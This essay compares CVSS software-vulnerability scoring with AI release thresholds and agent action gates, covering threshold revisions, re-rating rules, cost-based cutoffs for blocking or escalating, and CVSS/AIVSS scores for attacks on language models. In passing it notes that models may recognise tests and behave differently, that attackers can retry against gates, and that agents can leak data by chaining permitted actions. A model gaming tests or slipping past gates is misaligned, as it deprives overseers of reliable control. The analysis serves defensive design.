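A rating can also become wrong if circumstances change and nobody revises it. For months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. The model and its capability rating stayed the same, but one of the conditions behind the safety argument changed. Similarly, a software flaw's score can stay at 8.8 after attackers start exploiting it.

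### When the developer rewrites the threshold

CVSS assessors can change how they rate a vulnerability, but they can't change the definition of Critical. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, can change that definition but has done so only by releasing new versions. Heartbleed's score rose under version 3 although the flaw hadn't changed, and people can still see which version produced each score. AI developers write their own thresholds and revise them more often than FIRST does.

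| Date | Revision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Only the upper levels led to specific commitments; the wider risk might change |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation | Models might become able to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
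| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause | Competitors were moving ahead, and its preset levels had proved more ambiguous than expected |
| By July 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold for biological weapons | Read literally, the old wording already covered many models |

Some of these revisions improve the measurement. Anthropic had good reason to rewrite a threshold that covered many models it wasn't meant to cover, because that threshold couldn't be used to identify which models need stronger safeguards. But dropping the commitment to pause changed what the company had to do, however accurately it measured its models.

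The timing of a revision can make it hard to tell the two apart. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There may be sound reasons to address that threat only at a higher level, but a developer that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that it did so because of the deadline.

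A developer could reduce such suspicion by rating its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing both sets of ratings. If no rating changed, the revision would be mostly a clarification. If a model dropped below the threshold, readers would know that the change came from the new wording and not from new evidence. Security companies can already make this comparison for flaws that have scores under two versions of CVSS.

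### How a fixed model becomes more capable

People can learn to get more out of a model without changing its weights. The simplest way is prompting, such as including worked examples or telling the model to check its answer before finishing. Tools add abilities the model lacks, such as running code, searching the web or keeping notes during a long task. Software around the model can split a job into steps and retry any that fail.

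*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements of this kind and estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A new technique equivalent to a fivefold increase would use up most of the roughly sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's first policy. Good evaluators already use strong prompts and tools, so their results should reflect part of the gain, but they can't test techniques that nobody has invented yet.

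More computing power at the time of use also helps, because it pays for more attempts. If a model completes a task 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

- Chance of success = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is then 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failures use few resources and a success is easy to recognise. Breaking into a test copy of a program meets both conditions, but growing a virus in a laboratory does not.

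The cost of attempting an attack with AI is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 worth of AI today would need about $770 worth in a year and $59 worth in two. The cost of some abilities falls even faster. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

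Suppose a developer clears a model because an attacker with a certain budget could afford only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success. If the price per attempt fell at the average rate, the same budget would buy 13 attempts a year later, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 49%. The developer's written result would still be correct for the one attempt the budget originally bought, but it would understate what the attacker could now do.

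Much of the fall in price comes from newer models that match an older one's score for less money, so the old model doesn't become 13 times cheaper to run each year. The estimate also covers benchmarks rather than real attacks. But an attacker can switch to a newer model, and safeguards on the original then protect less. A level based on a description, such as significant help to a novice, may keep its meaning for years. The test behind it becomes outdated much faster if it has a fixed budget, like the 100 million tokens Anterola and colleagues allowed for the simulated network attack. The limit makes different models comparable, but the same number of tokens costs less and less.

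### What a re-rating rule has to specify

A rule for re-rating must first specify its triggers. The easiest trigger is a fixed schedule. Anthropic's interval of three to six months between risk reports is reasonable for a slowly changing product, but the cost of a given AI ability falls on average by a factor of 1.9 in three months and 3.6 in six. A trigger based on a fourfold fall in cost, similar to Anthropic's old trigger for effective compute, would require new tests about every six and a half months, and sooner for abilities whose cost falls faster than average.

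Events should trigger a review as well, because they don't wait for the calendar:

| What the gate controls | Events that should trigger a new rating |
|---|---|
| Installing a security update | The first score; a second score on the other side of the cutoff; an EPSS score above a set level; an entry in KEV |
| Access to an AI model | A new tool or technique that raises test results; a successful jailbreak; a serious incident; a safeguard that staff find switched off; a change in who may use the model |
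| An agent's actions | A new tool or permission; a new version of the model; a change in the system it works on; the removal of human review |

When a flaw is added to KEV, NIST aims to analyse it within one business day. The trigger for correcting a bad score is much weaker, because it depends on an analyst happening to notice the error or a user reporting it.

The rule also has to specify who or what can change a rating. A program can safely raise a rating automatically, since the worst result is usually some unnecessary work or a blocked request. Lowering one should require a written reason and approval from someone who didn't make the original decision. In the n8n case, the company could have kept the flaw on its urgent list until someone checked why the score fell from 9.9 to 8.8. They would have found a disagreement about Scope and no evidence that the danger had passed. For an AI model,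 the person who approves a lower rating shouldn't be responsible for the release date.

Automatic increases need some limit, however. If the highest score from any organisation is enough to keep a flaw urgent, one careless assessor can fill the urgent list, which was Stenberg's complaint about NVD. A company can deal with this by having the increase expire after, say, a week unless a reviewer has confirmed the higher rating.

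Finally, the rule has to cover decisions that people or programs made under the old rating. This is fairly simple for security updates. If a score rises, the agent has to recheck the flaws it postponed fixing. If a score falls, the agent needn't remove installed updates, but it should get a person's approval before canceling a pending one.

When a rating changes, a gate like AURA, which stores and reuses old scores, should delete every stored approval that relied on the old rating and stop any actions it has approved but not yet run. Emails and many payments cannot be recalled, so the company also needs a log of the rating and the version of the rules behind each action. Staff can then find the affected actions, warn the people concerned and undo what they can.

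A developer that runs its own model can respond to a higher rating by adding classifiers, ending exemptions or withdrawing access. It should warn customers in advance where it safely can, because a hospital or a power company may have built a system on it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this. Anyone who releases weights therefore has to rate the model for the prompts and tools attackers may have years later, and the prices they may pay, or at least leave a wide enough margin to cover them.

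## What rating errors cost and how far the comparison with AI holds

A wrong rating does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision. An action gate that underestimates the risk of a payment may let money go to a thief, while one that overestimates it may delay payment of a supplier's invoice. The best cutoff depends on how much harm each mistake does, and a severity score measures at most one of those harms.

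### The rule for the best cutoff

Suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful. Let A be the cost of wrongly approving a harmful action and B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

- Approving: p × A
- Blocking: (1 − p) × B

Blocking is cheaper when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × B. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (A + B) > B, so the gate should block when:

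- p > B ÷ (A + B)

The table applies the rule to four actions with invented costs.

| Action | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a wrong approval | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a temporary file | $1 | $9 | 10% |
| Emailing a customer | $10 | $990 | 1% |
| Wiring money to a new supplier | $50 | $49,950 | 0.1% |
| Installing an urgent update on a hospital server | $40,000 | $60,000 | 40% |

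The wire transfer and the hospital update would get similar severity scores because they could do similar damage. But if each had a 5% chance of causing harm, the gate should block the transfer and allow the update, because delaying the update also puts the hospital at risk. No single severity cutoff can reliably do both. A company could instead estimate the chance of harm and set a separate cutoff for each kind of action.

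### When to ask a person

Most gates can also refer an action to a human. If a review always finds the right answer, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of the review. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) expresses this as a confidence level. An agent should ask when its confidence is below:

- 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

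If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask for a review whenever it is less than 95% sure it is right. If its confidence is four percentage points too high, it will act when its real chance of being right is only 91%. A company therefore has to check a model's confidence against how often it is actually right before using this cutoff.

People make mistakes too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a human gives the robot a correct answer 80% of the time, an uninformative one 15% and a wrong one 5%. The robot's penalty is 1 for a correct repair and 11 for a wrong one. If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask when it is less than 82% sure of its diagnosis. That cutoff falls to 59% when the penalty for asking is 3 and to 24% when it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

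An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent should ask immediately if submitting a question costs up to 1.5 units, only after three failed searches if it costs 8, and only after six if it costs 60.

A gate that can approve, refuse or ask a human needs two cutoffs, and it asks about the cases that fall between them. *CATWAY* (2026) derives these cutoffs for robots from weights for how bad each kind of mistake is. With its sample weights, a robot that is otherwise sure of a command should stop and ask once the chance that the command is unsafe reaches 1 in 19, or about 5%.

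Companies often can't estimate these costs and probabilities well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a cruder rule that refers an action to a human if the agent's confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or it exceeds a spending limit. This protects against rare disasters that the agent is wrongly confident about, but it would send every email to a reviewer, because sending an email is irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Finer classes of action would reduce the requests but take more work to maintain.

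### Illustration 1: a score near the cutoff

Suppose a flaw's true severity is 7.5, the cutoff is 7.0, and raters' errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1.0. The cutoff is half a standard error below the true value, so a rater scores the flaw below 7.0 about 31% of the time. Two independent raters land on opposite sides of the cutoff with a probability of:

- 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43, or 43%

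The standard error is invented, but changing a single CVSS answer can move a score by a full point. Averaging four independent ratings would halve the standard error and reduce the chance of a miss to 16%. Acting if either of two raters gives 7.0 or more requires fewer ratings and reduces the chance of a miss to about 10%. But this rule would flag a flaw whose true severity is 6.5 about 52% of the time, compared with 31% for one rater. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

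Automated gates can be inconsistent in the same way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reruns test cases through its gate to look for differing decisions on the same case, which it calls flapping. If the gate allows the same action six times and blocks it four times, Cursor takes this as a sign that the policy or prompt is too vague. At those rates, two runs would give different decisions 48% of the time.

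### Illustration 2: rare harm and many false alarms

An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its gate catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

The gate flags 90% of harmful actions (its coverage), but only 1.8% of the actions it flags are harmful (its efficiency). It may still be worth having. If a person reviews every flag at $5 each, the reviews cost about $2,540 and stop nine harmful actions, so they pay for themselves if the average harm exceeds about $280. Blocking every flagged action without review makes sense only if a harmful action costs more than about 55 times as much as a wrong block.

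The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises all nine. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They may still have been careful, since a perfect reviewer in the illustration would approve 98% of the flagged actions. But someone who sees 55 false alarms for every real one may well stop looking closely. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave 59 flags, about 15% of them real.

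### Illustration 3: small risks that add up

A task has twenty steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one step causes harm is:

- 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

Suppose an agent's task has twenty steps, each with a 1% chance of harm. A gate that blocks steps with more than a 2% chance of harm would approve all twenty, but if the steps are independent, the risk of the whole task is about 18%. To keep that total to 1%, each step would need a risk of about 0.05%. If the steps aren't independent, the total could be much lower than 18%. For example, if the only danger is that the agent has misunderstood the request, all the steps go wrong together and the total could be as low as 1%.

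A gate that rates each step separately can also miss harm that arises when steps are combined. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, but it may leak the file by doing one after the other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task requires. CVSS also rates flaws one at a time, but an agent can carry out a harmful sequence in seconds.

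### Illustration 4: ten releases without a failure

A developer that has released ten models without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26% per release, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were p, the chance of ten releases without a failure would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 26%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 25 years of monthly releases without a failure.

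The calculation understates the problem because it treats the releases as repeated trials of the same thing. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so ten safe releases of weaker models are limited evidence about the eleventh.

### Where software flaws differ from models and actions

The main lesson of the CVSS record is that a severity cutoff alone is a poor guide to which cases need urgent action. The table shows how six differences between software flaws and AI affect that lesson.

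| Difference | Effect on the lesson for release gates | Effect on the lesson for action gates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Weaker | Stronger |
| Outcome data | Weaker | Stronger |
| Reversibility | Weaker | Weaker for irreversible actions, unchanged for others |
| Raters' interests | Stronger | Weaker if the company running the agent pays for the harm |
| Adaptation to the gate | Stronger | Stronger |
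| Number of metrics | Irrelevant | Stronger |

CVSS assessors typically spend about five minutes on a score and have tens of thousands of flaws to rate each year. A developer releases a few major models a year and can study each for weeks, so it can avoid mistakes that come from haste. A gate on an agent's actions has to decide in moments, and one busy agent can produce more cases in a month than a human team could review. The false alarms in the second illustration are therefore a bigger problem for agents than for most security teams.

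Sensors record which software flaws attackers exploit, and researchers have used those records to test CVSS cutoffs and train EPSS. Developers lack comparable records for model releases, so a capability threshold might predict harm better or worse than CVSS predicts exploitation. A company that runs agents can record thousands of actions and their results within months. It can then test its severity score against those results, so it has less excuse for relying on a score that predicts them poorly.

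Patching a flaw that nobody would have exploited wastes a few hours, but failing to stop a catastrophic weapon can't be undone, so the cutoff rule favours acting on a very low probability of harm. Most flaws above a CVSS cutoff have no known exploitation. If most of the models stopped by a release gate would also have caused no harm, that would be a weak objection to the gate. The same objection is weak against a gate on wire transfers, which are hard to reverse, but good against one that interrupts an agent whenever it edits a draft, since edits are easy to undo.

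People who score software flaws can gain from a high or a low score. Bug-bounty platforms pay researchers for reporting flaws, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may exaggerate the damage to earn a reward. The data included only four such platforms, so the evidence is weak. But the public can at least compare a platform's score with someone else's.

An AI developer has far more at stake and often no second rater. It may also bear only a fraction of the harm, which raises its cutoff. Suppose wrongly delaying a release would cost $10 million and releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in damage. The rule gives a cutoff of 0.1%. If the developer would pay for only 1% of the damage, or $100 million, an honest calculation of its own best cutoff would give 9.1%, about 91 times as high. A company that runs an agent usually bears the losses from both kinds of mistake itself,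 unless the agent harms outsiders, such as by sending them spam.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, and its developer may train it in ways that improve its test results more than its safety. A software flaw doesn't change in response to scoring, although attackers can change which flaws they use. Attackers can also probe an action gate until something gets through. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for the quality of text but not for irreversible actions, because an attacker can try again. If a gate stops 90% of independent attempts, an attacker has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in 10 tries. The gate should therefore suspend an agent after a few blocked attempts instead of judging each attempt separately.

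**Number of metrics.** A release threshold is usually a single description of a dangerous ability, with no formula to combine separate answers, so complaints about CVSS's weights and tied scores don't apply to it. Assessors can still disagree about whether a model fits the description. Many action gates add up weighted ratings, as CVSS does, and their designers also chose the weights largely by judgement. Adding metrics doesn't necessarily help, because it gives raters more to disagree about.

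### CVSS applied to attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) also applied CVSS directly to AI, rating 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven groups. The groups included jailbreaks, theft of private training data and poisoning of training data. The researchers also used SSVC; DREAD, which averages five ratings such as damage and reproducibility; and the Risk Rating from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o, supplied the ratings, and the researchers checked the systems' reasoning.

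Many of the ratings hardly varied. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 were classed under SSVC as having a proof of concept. In the four groups covering filter evasion, data extraction, inference about training data and poisoning, 28 of the 32 attacks received SSVC's most urgent recommendation. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for such attacks. They proposed adding success rates and finer levels, and accounting for harms such as misinformation.

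The data don't fully support the conclusion. Similar attacks ought to get similar scores, and scores for ordinary software flaws cluster too. SSVC ratings also depend on what an attack would do to a particular organisation, so they can't separate cases well when the researchers haven't specified a victim.

The CVSS scores had a different weakness in some groups. Of the eight data-extraction attacks, five scored 6.8 and three scored 8.6, and their ratings differed only on Attack Complexity. A cutoff of 7.0 would have separated these attacks by that rating alone.

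The AI-generated ratings also add some doubt. In a trial on nine older CVEs, they matched NVD's CVSS answers exactly for seven, but NVD's scores may have been in the models' training data. One of the two mismatches was CVE-2019-9042, the Sitemagic flaw discussed earlier. The AI systems rated it as requiring no privileges, which would raise its score from 7.2 to 9.8.

Later work found similar problems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gave many threats to language-model systems the same severity level. It rated six Critical under OWASP's Risk Rating and none under CVSS. *CORTEX* (2025) proposed a composite risk score for AI systems, partly because CVSS doesn't adjust for AI-specific risks.

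*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) kept the CVSS formula but applied it to whole attack paths in a healthcare system. The researchers rated how easy each path was to exploit, using ratings from similar CVEs where no exact match existed, and scored the damage last, according to what the attacker achieved. This is a sensible use of CVSS because the same attack may be harmless in a demonstration and dangerous in a hospital. However, nobody has tested the ratings taken from similar CVEs against real attacks.

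### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing a score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP published version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. An assessor rates each feature 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum is F. The calculation is:

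- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The bands are the same as in CVSS.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and F is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the final score is 7.1, or High. OWASP usefully concludes that restricting the agent would help more than patching the flaw. But if the assessor had rated one feature one step lower, such as 0.5 instead of 1, the final score would have been 6.7, or Medium.

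The ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, so an AIVSS cutoff of 7.0 would flag all of them. This follows from the formula. If a flaw has a proof of concept, weak safeguards and an F of 6.5, the lowest in the examples, any CVSS score of at least 1.8 produces a High rating. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which lowers even a 10.0 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong safeguards can reach the High band. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it with data from users.

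CVSS alone can err in the other direction, by scoring too low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to agents. The average CVSS version 4.0 score was 1.84 for skills that exposed data and 2.30 for those with supply-chain problems, though a language model judge classified both groups as suspicious. None of the seven categories of malicious skill averaged more than 4.54. A cutoff of 7.0 would probably let most of these skills through, while the same cutoff on AIVSS flags all of OWASP's examples. Neither source measured harm, so these results don't show which score is more accurate.

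OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings within a band, so it treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. But it calls the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 "meaningful" because they fall in different bands. With the standard error from the first illustration, two flaws with true scores of 6.8 and 7.2 would come out in the wrong order 39% of the time. A band boundary doesn't make the measurement more precise. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC decision tree to use alongside the score.

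### A precaution or a queue

One objection to the comparison with CVSS is that a release gate is a precaution, while security teams use CVSS to set priorities. They can't patch everything at once, so it matters whether the flaws they rank highest are the ones attackers will use. A developer assessing a single model only has to decide whether it might be dangerous enough to justify extra safeguards. Adding them can be right even if no attack ever comes, just as building codes require fire doors although most buildings never burn down.

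The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The safeguards pay for themselves if that chance is above:

- $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.1%

A gate that applied these safeguards to models with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would raise a false alarm 499 times out of 500 and still be worth using. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the gate by its efficiency, as researchers judged CVSS. The value of committing to a threshold in advance also has no close equivalent in ranking flaws.

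The reply doesn't address the other criticisms of CVSS. Whoever decides whether the model has reached the threshold can still misjudge it, have an interest in the answer or rely on an outdated test. Precautions cost something too. If the safeguards cost $5 billion instead, because they kept the model from many medical researchers, the break-even chance would be 10%. If almost every new model triggers the same safeguards, the threshold no longer separates models, and the developer may as well apply them to every model.

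The use of scores in OWASP's guidance on releasing agents fits the reply fairly well. A committee combines the AIVSS score with its own judgement to class each system as High, Moderate or Low risk, and systems in higher classes get deeper review and stronger safeguards. A score that is somewhat too high then leads to some extra testing, and the committee can correct the error.

The same reply can apply to action gates for a few irreversible actions, such as deleting backups, where a company may want a human to check every case. For other actions, the gates do sort a queue. Reviewers can check only so many of an agent's actions a day, and every false alarm takes time from a case that might be real.
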